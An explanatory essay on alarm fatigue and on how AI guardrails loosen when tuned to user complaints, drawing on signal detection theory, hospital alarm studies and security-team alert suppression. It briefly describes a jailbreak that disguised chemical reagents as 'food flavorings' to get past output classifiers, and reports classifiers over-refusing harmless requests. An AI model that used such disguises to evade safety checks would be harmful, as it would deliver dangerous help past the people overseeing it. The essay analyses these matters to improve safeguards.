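# Alarm fatigue and the loosening of AI guardrails tuned by user feedback

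## How a guardrail decides, and what its two kinds of error cost

An AI guardrail is any mechanism that blocks, reroutes or questions an AI system's input, output or actions. Companies build guardrails to stop chatbots from helping with weapons or fraud, and to stop AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, from deleting the wrong files. Guardrails miss some harm and also stop many harmless things. People who are repeatedly stopped for no good reason get tired of it and click through the warnings, switch them off or complain, and the company that runs the guardrail has good reason to listen. The worry is that adjusting a guardrail in response to complaints weakens it a little each time, until it lets through harm that nobody agreed to allow. Whether this can happen depends partly on how the guardrail decides what to stop.

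### The forms a guardrail takes

Developers train a model to decline certain requests, so a refusal can be one of the model's own answers. They also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that score each request or answer for risk. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) treats the two as separate layers, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the same arrangement for Claude Fable 5, a model the company released in June 2026. Each layer makes its own errors. Anthropic reports that the model itself very rarely refuses harmless requests about matters such as user wellbeing or bias, a fault known as over-refusal, but that the company's cybersecurity classifiers stopped many harmless requests.

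An input classifier checks the request and an output classifier checks the answer, and an attacker can exploit the fact that neither checks the two together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looks innocent when the answer is read by itself. The paper's remedy is an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request.

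Agents need a guardrail on what they do as well as on what they write. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes replacing these prompts with a classifier that checks the riskier actions.

The harm from a mistaken block depends largely on what happens next. When a safety filter in Google's Gemini API blocks a request, the developer gets an error message and no answer. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to a less capable model, called a fallback, so the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. In auto mode, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and usually finds another way, so the mistake often leads to just one retry.

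### Score, threshold and a worked example

A guardrail acts when a classifier's score passes a threshold, so raising the threshold loosens the guardrail. Google's *Safety settings*, the documentation for the Gemini filters, describes a threshold that developers can set. The system rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and the developer can block only the high band, the top two bands or the top three. For recent models, the adjustable filters are off by default. Google warns that the score measures probability, not severity, so "The robot punched me" may score higher than "The robot slashed me up", though many readers would think the second worse.

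A guardrail can make two kinds of error. It can flag a harmless item, which is a false alarm, or let a harmful item through, which is a miss. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 1 in 1,000 is harmful (the base rate). That makes 1,000 harmful requests and 999,000 harmless ones. The scores of the harmless requests follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The harmful scores follow a curve of the same shape with mean 2. The curves overlap because some harmless requests look harmful, and vice versa. At a threshold of 1, the classifier flags the 15.87% of harmless requests that score more than one standard deviation above the harmless average, about 158,500 a day. It misses the 15.87% of harmful requests that score more than one standard deviation below the harmful average, about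 159 a day.

| Threshold | False alarms a day | Misses a day | Harmful requests caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158,500 | 159 | 841 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 22,700 | 500 | 500 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1,350 | 841 | 159 | 10.5% |

The higher the threshold already is, the fewer false alarms a further increase removes for each extra harmful request it lets through. Raising it from 1 to 2 removes about 400 false alarms per extra harmful request, but raising it from 2 to 3 removes only 63.

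Choosing the best row requires a judgment about harm that statistics cannot provide. Anyone who chooses 2 over 1 has judged, knowingly or not, that one more missed request does less damage than 400 interruptions. That may be right for crude jokes but wrong for help with a pathogen. The two kinds of error also affect different people. A user whose harmless question the guardrail stops knows it at once and can complain. A user who got help with a fraud will not report it, and the victim may never learn that an AI system was involved. A provider that raises the threshold slightly with each complaint is therefore responding to false alarms and hardly at all to misses.

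### When harm is rare, most flags are wrong

At a threshold of 2, the classifier catches half of the harmful requests and flags only 2.3% of the harmless ones. But because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, 500 of the roughly 23,200 flags it raises each day, or about 2%, are correct.

The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds that a request is harmful before any flag, here 1 to 999, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the share of harmful requests flagged divided by the share of harmless requests flagged. At a threshold of 2 it is 50% over 2.3%, or about 22, so the odds that a flag is correct are 22 to 999. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, uses this rule to work out how good a predictor must be. If 1% of cases are true ones, a flag is right half the time only when the likelihood ratio reaches 99, whether a person or software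 makes the prediction. If 1 in 1,000 are, the ratio must reach 999. The classifier in the example reaches that ratio at a threshold of about 4.2, where it catches 14 harmful requests a day and misses 986.

Test results can hide all of this, because testers often use about as many harmful cases as harmless ones. In *SITO*, a study commissioned by the software company ImproveIT Solutions, Tuzhykov (2026) tested a commercial service that screens messages on platforms with young users. On a balanced set of synthetic English messages, 95.7% of the service's flags for social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access) were correct. For traffic in which 1% of messages are harmful, Tuzhykov calculated a cautious lower bound of 8.3% for the share of correct flags.

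A person who has come to expect the next flag to be wrong is usually right, so the habit of ignoring flags is hard to train away.

### Moving the threshold, or telling the cases apart better

A provider that finds 22,700 false alarms a day too many can raise the threshold to 3, which cuts false alarms to 1,350 but raises misses from 500 to 841. It can also build a better classifier. Suppose the new one gives harmful requests an average score of 3 and leaves harmless scores unchanged. With the threshold at 3, there are again 1,350 false alarms, but misses stay at 500. With the threshold at 2.5, there are 6,200 false alarms and 309 misses, both lower than the original figures. The better classifier improves discrimination, which is how well a guardrail separates harmful from harmless items, wherever the threshold is set.

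Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics and psychology, has a measure for each. Let H be the share of harmful items flagged, F the share of harmless items flagged, and z the function that turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ measures discrimination, and c measures the threshold's position. In the worked example, d′ is 2 in every row of the table, while c goes from 0 to 1 to 2. The formulas need only the two shares, so they also work for trained refusals, where there is no score to inspect. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses c as a model's "refusal threshold", with a lower c meaning that the model refuses more.

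Rewording a model's instructions mostly trades one kind of error for the other. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation. Some prompts stressed refusing, others answering, asking for clarification and so on, and each had one vague version and two more explicit ones. All 13 models refused more readily under the refusing prompts than under the answering ones, with an average c of 0.30 against 0.55. More explicit instructions, such as a rule to refuse when unsure, also lowered c, from 0.51 to 0.36. Discrimination hardly changed, with a d′ of 2.36 for the vague prompts and 2.41 for the most explicit. The exact values are uncertain because the labels came from a small judge model that agreed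 with a human rater on only 69% of a sample, and the three most advanced models saw no more than 30 requests each, but the direction of the shift in c was nearly uniform.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier study in the same line as Cunningham and colleagues' work, found that a classifier wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from one standard test and 26% from a much harder one. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer of these false alarms while resisting attacks equally well. Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused less of its ordinary traffic and failed against fewer serious attacks than the older design they compared it with.

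Real updates often change both discrimination and the threshold, which can make the result misleading. *AgentAbstain* (2026) measured how well AI agents hold back when they should not act. Between two generations of DeepSeek's models, d′ barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76, so the main change was a looser threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 discriminated better than GPT-5.4, with d′ up from 1.37 to 1.78, but its c also rose, from 0.13 to 0.47. Under the formulas, those figures imply that false alarms fell from about 21% to 9%, while misses, the bad cases let through, rose from about 29% to 34% despite the better discrimination.

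The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode shows the same mixture. Its quick first stage, which Anthropic tuned to err toward blocking, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous ones. A second stage reasons at length about whatever the first has flagged. Together, the two stages reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. By the formulas above, d′ rose from about 2.9 to 3.6. Raising the first stage's threshold enough to get the same drop in false alarms would have increased misses to roughly 40%. These figures are rough because the test set had only 52 real dangerous actions, but adding the second stage clearly worked better than raising the threshold would have.

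Tuzhykov found the opposite case. The risk score for gambling harm perfectly separated harmful from harmless English messages, but the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful ones because the rule that turned scores into actions was too lax for that set of messages.

### No perfect guardrail

In general, a guardrail cannot escape the trade-off between its two kinds of error by getting better at telling forbidden texts from permitted ones. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a model that can produce any finite text. It proves that a perfect guard, one that stops every forbidden text and no permitted ones, is possible for every decidable policy and for no others. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always work out whether a text breaks it. The core of the proof is that a perfect guard would itself be such an algorithm. A ban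 on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on every program that would ever perform a harmful action is not. Under the second ban, any guard that catches all the forbidden outputs must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

The theorem is about the number of texts and sets no lower limit on the average error, so a guardrail can still be very accurate on the traffic it actually meets. If outputs have a fixed maximum length, a perfect guardrail is possible in principle, though it may be hard to find. A monitor that sees every action of a running program and can stop each one can enforce a list of forbidden actions exactly. But Amer and colleagues add that a low average error offers little protection against an adversary, who picks the inputs that the guardrail gets wrong. They advise writing a guardrail policy as a tolerated error rate under stated conditions of use, and being open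 about which errors it accepts.

### Ignoring, suppressing, retuning

False alarms provoke three kinds of response. People ignore the flags, or they suppress them, or the provider retunes the guardrail.

Alarm fatigue is the decline in people's response to alarms after many that needed no action. It affects whoever has to answer the alarm, such as a nurse, a security analyst, or a programmer facing a permission prompt. The term comes from hospitals, but even there it has no agreed definition. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that many described it only loosely. The review's own working definition includes sensory overload and emotional strain as well as slower or weaker responses. An alarm that needs no action isn't necessarily false, since a monitor can report a real change that requires no response. *Alert Fatigue*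 (2019), a primer from the US government patient-safety site PSNet, warns that clinicians end up ignoring critical alerts along with trivial ones. When a person sees an alert and decides to go ahead anyway, that is called an override.

Fatigue weakens a guardrail even when nobody changes its settings. In the worked example, a threshold of 1 flags 841 harmful requests. If a person must act on each flag, and tired reviewers act on a random half of them, they stop about 420 of those requests. With a threshold of 2, reviewers who act on every flag stop 500. A stricter guardrail can therefore protect less than a looser one, and a provider that loosens its guardrail to keep people's attention may be doing the right thing.

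Suppression is a setting or rule that stops a class of flags from appearing or taking effect. It applies to every later case in that class, including harmful ones that nobody anticipated.

The provider decides whether to retune a guardrail, and this matters most when the guardrail blocks requests outright, because users cannot click past it. Anonto and colleagues state that false refusals push developers to loosen safety constraints, but their experiments test how consistently models treat paraphrases of one request, not whether this pressure exists. If it does, it can lead to threshold erosion, a gradual loosening of a guardrail that raises misses without anyone having decided to accept them. It is not erosion when a company weighs the extra misses and raises the threshold anyway, even if the decision is a bad one. Better discrimination is not erosion either, as long as the threshold does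 not also rise so far that misses increase.

From outside, it is hard to tell whether a guardrail's boundary has moved or its classifier has become more accurate, because users notice only that false alarms have fallen. In the worked example, false alarms fall from 22,700 to 1,350 either way, but moving the boundary adds 341 misses a day, while sharpening the classifier adds none. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an Anthropic update that did both. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests as a "safety margin", so it can stop blocking some of them with few extra misses.

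## What repeated false alarms do to hospital staff

Much of the evidence on how people react to alarms that rarely matter comes from two kinds of hospital alarm. Bedside monitors sound when a patient's heart rhythm, breathing or blood oxygen looks dangerous. Prescribing alerts appear on a doctor's screen when a drug order seems to clash with the patient's allergies, kidney function or other medicines. When staff tire of these alarms, nurses respond to monitors late or not at all, and doctors click past prescribing alerts.

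### Nurses and bedside monitors

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports a total of 2,558,760 monitor alarms for 461 patients in five San Francisco intensive care units over 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Nurse researchers checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm problems against the stored recordings and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient with a weak heart signal produced 45% of the alarms they checked, so the false-alarm rate might differ in another month.

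Even the true alarms seldom required treatment. The researchers found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly heartbeat, after excluding one patient whose implanted device kept correcting the rhythm. Only 12 of these episodes, in six patients, lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening.

It is harder to show that so many alarms slow nurses down. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital. They called an alarm actionable if it was accurate and the patient's condition warranted treatment or a consultation. By that standard, 87% of the alarms about patients' condition in intensive care and 99% of those on the general ward were not actionable. They then timed how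 long nurses took to enter or look into an unattended room after a potentially critical alarm, and grouped the times by how many nonactionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
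|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, response times lengthened across the whole distribution. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurse was or how ill the child was, and Bonafide and colleagues say only that alarm fatigue could explain the pattern. A slow response can also be reasonable given the alarms of the past two hours. If a loose sensor has already set off a monitor forty times, the next alarm probably has the same cause.

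Bonafide's group later filmed 100 patients and 38 nurses and did adjust for such differences. This time the number of recent alarms that needed no action had no effect on response time, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). The type of alarm did matter, with a median response time of 1.2 minutes for alarms signaling a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes for the rest. Nurses with a single patient took 3.5 minutes, and those with more than two took 10.6. Nurses also came sooner when no family member was in the room to keep watch.

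Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms in the later study needed action, and nurses answered those in under a minute on average, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* That average comes from at most 50 alarms, but it suggests that the nurses were good at guessing which alarms mattered. The study does not rule out fatigue that builds over years. Nurses in their first year responded in 4.4 minutes and more experienced ones in 8.8, which could mean that attention declines with time or that nurses learn which alarms can wait.

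Staff who assume an alarm is false are sometimes wrong. Drew and colleagues describe a death that made the news in 2010, in which monitors sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before a patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013), a warning from the largest US accreditor of hospitals, lists 80 deaths and 13 serious injuries related to alarms over about four years. It also cites a federal database with more than 560 alarm-related deaths from a similar period.

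Not all of these deaths resulted from alarm fatigue. ECRI (2013), a nonprofit that studies medical safety, lists the main causes of the Joint Commission's cases, including missing or inadequate alarm systems, wrong settings, alarms that staff could not hear from where they were, and alarms that someone had inappropriately turned off. Hospitals report such events voluntarily, so the true number is probably higher, and the reports can't be used to calculate a rate.

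### Why doctors override prescribing alerts

Articles on prescribing alerts often say that clinicians override 49% to 96% of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) takes this range from a 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts, Vulto and Berg. The figure is two decades old, though a later review of 23 studies found almost the same range, 46% to 96%. The 2006 review is hard to cite as proof of fatigue, because it found no evidence across studies that clinicians who received more alerts overrode a larger share of them.

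Override rates have risen in some places. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) cites a study by Topaz and colleagues of two large academic medical centers, where clinicians overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. The share they accepted fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%. A smaller study in the same review found that the override rate rose from 69% in 2001 to 81% in 2006, while the number of alerts in its samples went from 105 to 420.

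Fatigue could explain a trend like this, but so could worsening alerts. Légat and colleagues describe allergy lists that contain outdated entries and ordinary side effects recorded as allergies, and software that warns about whole families of related drugs. As such entries accumulate, a doctor will override more alerts even without becoming less attentive.

Ancker and colleagues tested two possible explanations for alert fatigue, cognitive overload and desensitization. In cognitive overload, clinicians receive more information than they have the time or mental capacity to sort, so they miss useful alerts among useless ones. In desensitization, they respond less and less to an alert simply because they have seen it before. Reducing the number of uninformative alerts would address overload, while retiring old alerts or changing how they look would address desensitization.

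The study used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. They received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. If clinicians were overloaded, those with more work, more complicated patients or more repeated alerts should have accepted a smaller share. Clinicians who were becoming desensitized should have accepted a new reminder often at first and then less and less.

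The data supported the overload explanation better, but only in part. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. This effect multiplies in the statistical model, so two extra reminders per visit would roughly halve acceptance. Acceptance dropped a further 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The amount of work, measured in patients and visits, made no difference. The pattern for drug alerts was similar but weaker, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left the rate little room to fall.

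The study tested desensitization much less thoroughly, because only six new reminders ran long enough to follow over time. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of them, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients seen late in the season had already had the shot elsewhere. But the typical clinician was already getting more than 4,000 reminders a year and may have been thoroughly desensitized before any of the six appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from a trial by Embi and Leonard, in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

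The evidence for overload has weak points too. It comes from comparing clinicians with one another, so it cannot show that a given doctor would accept more reminders if the system sent fewer. Clinicians who received more *drug* alerts per visit accepted more reminders, the opposite of what overload predicts, and the researchers could only suggest that some unmeasured patient trait was responsible. Clinicians also overrode 88% of repeated reminders when the first had been overridden, compared with 52% when it had been accepted. Fatigue may not explain this difference, because a doctor who has decided that a patient does not need a test will probably decide the same when the reminder comes back.

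### Many overrides are correct

A high override rate shows that doctors often reject the software's alerts, but not whether they are right to do so. The later review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), covers 23 studies in which pharmacists or doctors checked overrides against patients' charts. They judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. In the studies that the review tabulates by type of alert, the share was at least 83% for drug-allergy alerts, 12% to 87.5% for kidney-function alerts, and zero to 84% for drug-interaction alerts.

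Drug allergy alerts are often useless. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined all 101,492 alerts of this kind that prescribers received at a large Alabama hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. The drug ordered was the same as the one on the patient's allergy list in fewer than one case in ten; the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52% the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress between half and two-thirds of the alerts, but they also raise the possibility that prescribers override nearly all alerts out of habit.

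Their own figures give some support to the habit explanation. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of the alerts warning of a potentially life-threatening reaction and 98.9% of the others. They overrode 98.9% when the patient had taken the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. Someone weighing each alert would presumably treat these cases differently, as the Philadelphia nurses did when they answered lethal-rhythm alarms nearly nine times as fast as other alarms. But almost all the alerts in every category may have been wrong, and the study did not review charts to find out. The reasons prescribers gave are little help, because doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often see the alert coming and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

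Better evidence of fatigue would show that receiving many alerts leads clinicians to override some inappropriately. Ancker and colleagues mention one small study of this kind, in which experts reviewed clinicians' responses to interaction alerts for the blood thinner warfarin. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time.

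Inappropriate overrides are also associated with harm. Poly and colleagues describe an intensive care study in which 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries followed every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 for every 100 appropriate ones. The odds of injury were about six times as high, and patients stayed in intensive care 2.25 days longer. Doctors may have to place riskier orders for sicker patients, who may also suffer more injuries, so the inappropriate overrides may not have caused all of the difference.

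Another intensive care study in the same review examined overrides of alerts about drug doses. Reviewers judged 88.8% of the overrides appropriate. Injuries followed 1.3% of these and 5% of the inappropriate ones. Because appropriate overrides were so much more common, they still accounted for about 12 of the 18 injuries per 1,000 overrides. Even perfect attention would therefore have prevented only about a third of the injuries.

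### What happens when hospitals cut the alarms

If most alarms are useless, a hospital can reduce their number by adjusting the limits that trigger them. Drew and colleagues describe a patient with a permanent irregular heartbeat whose heart rate hovered between 130 and 135, just above the default limit of 130. The monitor generated an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Raising the limit to 150 would have prevented most of the heart-rate alarms, but nobody raised it.

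Suppose a hospital widens the alarm limits on one unit and compares the few weeks before the change with the few weeks after. Audible alarms fall steeply, staff find no patient harmed by a missed alarm, and emergency calls for resuscitation halve.

The drop in alarms would be too large to be chance, but the safety result would be much less certain. Comparing one unit before and after a change cannot separate the effect of the new settings from that of a different mix of patients, or of the extra attention staff pay to alarms during a project about alarms. A single unit has so few resuscitation calls that their number can halve by chance. Finding no harm is also weak evidence of safety when the harm is rare. If none of 300 patients comes to harm, the true risk could still be as high as 1%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb (3 divided by the number of patients). In San Francisco, Drew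 and colleagues counted six patients with a sustained, life-threatening rhythm across five intensive care units in a month. A pilot on one unit over a few weeks might include one or two such patients, too few to tell whether staff now miss more of these rhythms.

A falling override rate can be just as misleading. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where the pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. The rate could have fallen that much without any change in the pharmacists' behavior. Suppose they had been getting 1,000 alerts and overriding 930. If the hospital removed 500 alerts that they always overrode, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86%. To learn whether attention improved, the hospital would have to compare responses to the alerts it kept, before and after the change.

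A monitor that waits before sounding can give more accurate alarms as well as fewer of them, because it can separate brief changes from lasting problems. Changes in the ST segment, one part of the heart tracing, can mean that the heart muscle is short of blood, but only if they last at least a minute. In the San Francisco cardiac unit that monitored for them, 91% of the 6,196 ST-segment alarms ended within a minute. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) found that 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. However, waiting also delays every real alarm, which may be fine for a slow change but deadly when the heart has stopped.

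### How far the hospital evidence applies to AI guardrails

The arithmetic of rare events applies to AI guardrails as it does to hospital alarms. In the later Philadelphia study, 0.4% of alarms needed action, close to the 0.5% of flags that were correct at the lowest threshold in the worked example. Overrides are also hard to interpret in both settings. A company that sees users approve 98% of its warnings cannot tell from that number whether the users have stopped reading or the warnings are bad. To find out, it would need someone to judge a sample of the decisions afterward and see whether users respond differently to the warnings that matter.

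The effect of repeated alerts probably applies to AI agents as well. An agent that asks permission for the same kind of command twenty times in an afternoon resembles a clinical reminder that returns at every visit. The clinical evidence suggests cutting the repeats first, but it does not show whether people would then read the remaining requests more carefully.

Hospitals have backups that many AI users lack. AHRQ's *Observing sources of system resilience using in situ alarm simulations* (2023), a US government summary of a study that staged low-oxygen alarms on children's wards, lists second notifications, teamwork and direct sight of the patient among the things that help when an alarm might otherwise go unanswered. A programmer working alone with an agent may be the only person who sees its request for approval, and an approved command can take effect at once. Fatigue slows a nurse's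 response to alarms, but a tired programmer has good reason to respond quickly, because work can't continue until the prompt is gone.

Nurses and doctors also want to keep the patient alive, which is the purpose of the alarm. A chatbot user whose request is flagged wants the answer, and in the cases that matter most, that user is the person the guardrail is meant to stop. Letting the user override the flag would then defeat its purpose, however good the user's judgment. People who want forbidden help can also look for whatever a looser guardrail lets through, whereas heart rhythms do not adapt to a monitor's settings. A hospital that widens its alarm limits and sees no harm for a year has some reason to expect the same next year, but an AI company that loosens a guardrail has less, because attackers may need time to find the gap.

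The people who set hospital alarms tend to find out when a patient is harmed, because the patient is on site and the chart records what happened. Reviewers can then compare the override with the outcome. Even so, a trial on one unit can hardly show whether reducing alarms leads to more deaths. An AI provider would learn even less from the same experiment, because it seldom hears of harm that its guardrail missed.

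## How security teams silence alerts

Security teams write or adjust many of their own detection rules, so they can change a rule that keeps raising alerts that waste their time. Hospital staff mostly have to accept the alarms their equipment produces.

A security operations center (SOC) is a team that watches an organization's computers for intruders. Security tools record logins, file changes and network connections, and raise an alert when this activity matches a detection rule, which describes a pattern that may mean an attack. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 publications, describes the usual division of labor. Tier 1 analysts triage the alerts, closing those that look harmless and passing the rest to tier 2 for investigation. Tier 3 hunts for hidden threats. When a rule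 keeps producing alerts that analysts close, someone tunes it.

Real attacks are even rarer among these alerts than emergencies are among hospital alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how detection rules accumulate exceptions, cites measurements from one center that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, or between 2 and 13 a day, corresponded to real attacks. The share of alarms that needed action in the later Philadelphia study was 40 times as high.

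### What analysts mean by a false positive

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) asked security practitioners about the quality of their alerts. They surveyed 20 online and then interviewed 21 at seven security operations centers, mostly in person and for about an hour each. Five of the centers monitored other organizations' networks for a fee, and two monitored their own. The researchers sorted the interview transcripts by theme.

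In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often report a security event when there is none, and two disagreed. Five thought the tools often miss attacks, six did not, and nine took no side. Many may not know, because a missed attack raises no alert.

The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. Other figures varied widely. One survey respondent said 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200 were.

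The interviews also showed that "false positive" covers two problems. Alahmadi and colleagues reserve "false alarm" for an alert with no real security event behind it, such as one from a badly written rule. A "benign trigger" is an alert from a rule that worked as intended, but on activity that the organization has a legitimate reason for or has chosen to accept. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java can be correct every time and still flood analysts with alerts, because many companies knowingly run outdated Java. The researchers conclude that most of the 99% are benign triggers. At the center with measured figures, benign triggers made up 49% of all alerts.

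Better rules can fix the first problem, but the second requires local knowledge. One team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had just bought that company. Another saw a burst of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had told them about. No software vendor could have written either fact into a rule. AI guardrails face the same difficulty when someone asks for code to break into a server. The request may read the same whether or not the user owns the server, so reading the text more accurately will not help.

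The distinction may also explain why studies disagree. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff did not consider false positives a major problem. Analysts who think a tool is working correctly when it produces a benign trigger might well say that false positives are not a major problem, even while complaining about the number of alerts.

Customer pressure can lead analysts to report more alerts or fewer. At centers that serve outside clients, analysts fear looking incompetent or incurring fines if they fail to report something, and one engineer said that most are afraid *not* to raise an alert with the customer. Customers then object to some of the alerts. A manager at one such center described going through old tickets to find alerts that customers only half wanted, and tuning the rules to each customer's tolerance. The person bothered by the noise therefore often decides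 how much is tolerable, as with complaints about an AI guardrail.

Alahmadi and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, mostly at security companies, so their interviews cannot show how common any of this is. The interviews also don't measure whether tired analysts make more mistakes. Ndichu and colleagues propose to measure alert fatigue partly by the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift, but the evidence they cite for that fall is analysts' perceptions and practitioners' reports. The hospital studies provide more direct evidence because researchers timed nurses on film.

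### Five ways to make an alert go away

Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts facing a steady stream of useless alerts resort to blanket suppression rules, skim by severity, and rely too heavily on the tools' severity scores. Teams can silence an alert in several ways, which differ in how much they hide and for how long. Practices vary between teams and products, but the following are typical.

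| Method | What it silences | Who usually decides | What record remains | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing alerts in bulk | Alerts already in the queue | The analyst on duty | The closed alerts, often with one shared reason | Immediately: the next match raises a new alert |
| Excluding a computer, program or folder | All later matches from that source | The analyst or engineer who maintains the rule, sometimes at a customer's request | The exclusion itself, but no alerts; the activity may survive in raw logs | When someone removes it, unless its author set an end date |
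| Raising a rule's threshold | Weaker matches from every source | The engineer who maintains the rule | The new setting, and the old one if the team keeps past versions | When someone lowers it again |
| Disabling the rule | Everything the rule would catch | A senior engineer or manager | A rule marked as off | When someone turns it back on |
| Leaving the tool in report-only mode | No alerts, but the tool stops blocking | Whoever answers for the systems it might disrupt | All the alerts | When someone allows it to block |

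Closing alerts in bulk is the security analyst's equivalent of a doctor's override. The analyst can miss a real attack, but the rule doesn't change and the alerts stay on file. The next three methods are full suppression, because later cases never reach anyone. Raising a threshold might mean changing a rule's trigger from 10 failed logins in ten minutes to 50. This removes some alerts about employees who forgot their passwords, but it also hides an intruder who tries 40 passwords.

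Security teams often cannot disable a rule. One interviewee had a customer who apparently sold folding tables. Every sale set off a database attack alert, because the product's name, "drop table", is also a command that deletes data. The team could not turn the rule off without missing real attacks of that type, so an exclusion is the obvious compromise.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* gives two typical examples. A company's software deployment tool runs encoded commands, as intruders do, so the team excludes that tool. A backup program reads the disk directly, so the team excludes it too. Somebody who knows the environment makes each of these decisions under pressure, and each is right at the time. But the team usually doesn't record whether an attacker could arrange to fit the exclusion. In the rules the study examined, only 33.0% of exclusions based on a file's location named a protected system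 folder, where an attacker would need special privileges to add files.

A long history of harmless alerts is weak support for an exclusion. If alerts about the backup program were as likely to be real as any other alert at the measured center, or 1 in 10,000, a thousand in a row would still be harmless about 90% of the time. The argument for excluding the program has to rest on knowing what it does and who can alter it.

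A good exclusion improves discrimination at first, because it reduces false alarms without adding misses. Misses can increase later, even if nobody edits the rule, when an update changes the excluded program or another team starts using the excluded folder. An exclusion can therefore cause threshold erosion even though every decision behind it was sound. The same is true of the allow-rules that let a coding agent run certain commands without asking.

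Exclusions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules, according to *The Exclusion Ratchet*. This is unsurprising, because adding an exclusion reduces the noise the same day, while removing one takes work and may bring the noise back. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they lack the time to revisit rules written in a hurry, and exclusions probably get no more review. Sometimes the software also makes exclusions harder to limit. In *Screenconnect installer flagged by SentinelOne*, a customer thread about a blocked remote-support program, one user reported making exceptions for the program and complained that temporary exclusions were not easy to make.

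### Target, 2013: correct alerts and no response

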